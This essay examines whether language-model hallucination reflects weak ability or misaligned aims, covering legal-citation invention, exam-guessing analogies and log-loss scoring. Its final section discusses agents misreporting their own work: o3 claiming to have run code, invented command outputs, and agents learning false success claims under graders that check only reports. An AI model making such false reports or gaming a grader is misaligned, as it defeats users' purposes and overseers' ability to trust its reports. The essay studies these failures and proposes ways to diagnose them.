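If models can act toward goals, a model could hallucinate because it lacks ability or because it has the wrong aim. In *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss chatbots that invent court cases for legal documents. They call hallucination both "a limitation and a misalignment", where misalignment means that the system's aims differ from what people wanted.

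Lawyers support the arguments in their briefs with citations, each giving the names of the parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year. They almost never write that they don't know the relevant case law. So when a model hasn't learned a suitable case, the text most like a real brief is one with an invented citation. If one brief in 10,000 admitted ignorance where a citation belongs, an accurate predictor would write something in the form of a citation 9,999 times out of 10,000, whether or not it knew a case.

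Yudkowsky and Soares think that a model can still hallucinate when it is told to admit ignorance. It may write as a lawyer who would say "I don't know" if necessary but never needs to, because the imagined lawyer knows the law even where the network does not. They claim only that training on text reinforced this behaviour, not that the model has a motive to imitate lawyers.

Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares hallucination to guessing in an exam. As a pupil, he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never wrote "John Smith" when he didn't know a name, though it might occasionally have earned him a point. Asked about the cotton gin, a completely shameless pupil could write that Thomas Edison invented it in 1910 and cite a made-up historian. Alexander argues that training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones, so models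 always guess until post-training reduces the habit. He therefore sees hallucination as a failure to align the model's aims with ours rather than a sign of stupidity. He also cites features inside models that are associated with deception, but the evidence that these cause ordinary hallucinations is weak.

The exam comparison fits accuracy-only tests and rewards better than it fits pretraining. A pupil in an exam has to choose one answer, whereas a model in pretraining gives a probability to every possible continuation. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. For an unknown birthday, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a penalty of about 5.9, while putting 99% on one date and spreading the rest evenly gives an average penalty of about 10.5. Pretraining therefore penalizes unfounded confidence. The bluff appears when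 a program picks one of the dates and the sentence states it as fact.

Both accounts imply that different training should change how often a model makes things up, even if it knows no more than before. Wei and colleagues found this when they changed only the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares write that training for user satisfaction has not fixed hallucination in practice. That may be true, but Wei and colleagues trained for something other than user satisfaction. Gemini 4 Carbon's few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience also show that a capable model need not habitually make things up.

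Other falsehoods are harder to explain by incentives. When DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", the right number would have scored at least as well under any sensible reward. GPT-5.5 had no incentive to mispredict the effects of actions in a grid game. Simhi and colleagues added text to prompts, and models then gave wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. The models didn't need to guess, so the exam comparison doesn't apply. In some of these cases, an unusual prompt may have led the model to write as a less knowledgeable character, but the miscounted letters look like a failure of ability.

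A researcher could adapt Everitt and colleagues' method to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The researcher would first test, as a separate task, how well a model distinguishes its reliable answers from its unreliable ones, then check whether it uses that ability in ordinary replies. A model that gives a date only a 5% chance of being right when asked, but states it as fact in a biography, has the ability and doesn't use it. If the model gives the false date a 95% chance, telling it to be honest will help very little.

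### Agents that report work they have not done

Agents can make false statements about their own actions as well as about the world, as in Transluce's example of o3 claiming to have run code on a MacBook Pro. In a related problem, the reasoning models that Everitt and colleagues tried in the block tasks often hallucinated the environment's responses to their commands, which made systematic evaluation difficult.

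A model might invent a command's result simply because it predicts text. In a record of an agent's work, a result normally follows each command, so a model that keeps writing after a command may supply the result itself. The invented result would then serve no goal beyond continuing the record plausibly.

Training rewards may also explain some false answers. Suppose developers train an agent to repair programs, and a grader reads its final report without checking the repair. A false claim of success gets the same reward as a true one and takes less work. If the agent learns to make such claims, they help it get reward but defeat the user's purpose.

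An agent may also mistakenly report success. According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that assignments that appear finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct. In such cases, the agent may have done the work and missed a fault without inventing anything.

Someone who checks the record of an agent's actions can often tell these cases apart. Suppose an agent reports that a repaired program passes all 20 of its tests. If the record contains no test run, the agent invented the result. If the tests ran and only 18 passed, the agent misread or misreported the results. If all 20 passed and the program still fails, the report was true and the tests were inadequate.

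To investigate why an agent invented a result, researchers could repeat the training with a grader that checks the record instead of the report. If false reports then became rare while the agent's skill stayed the same, the old reward would be the likely cause. The cause matters more as agents improve, because a more capable agent should misread fewer test results but could write more convincing false reports if developers kept rewarding them.
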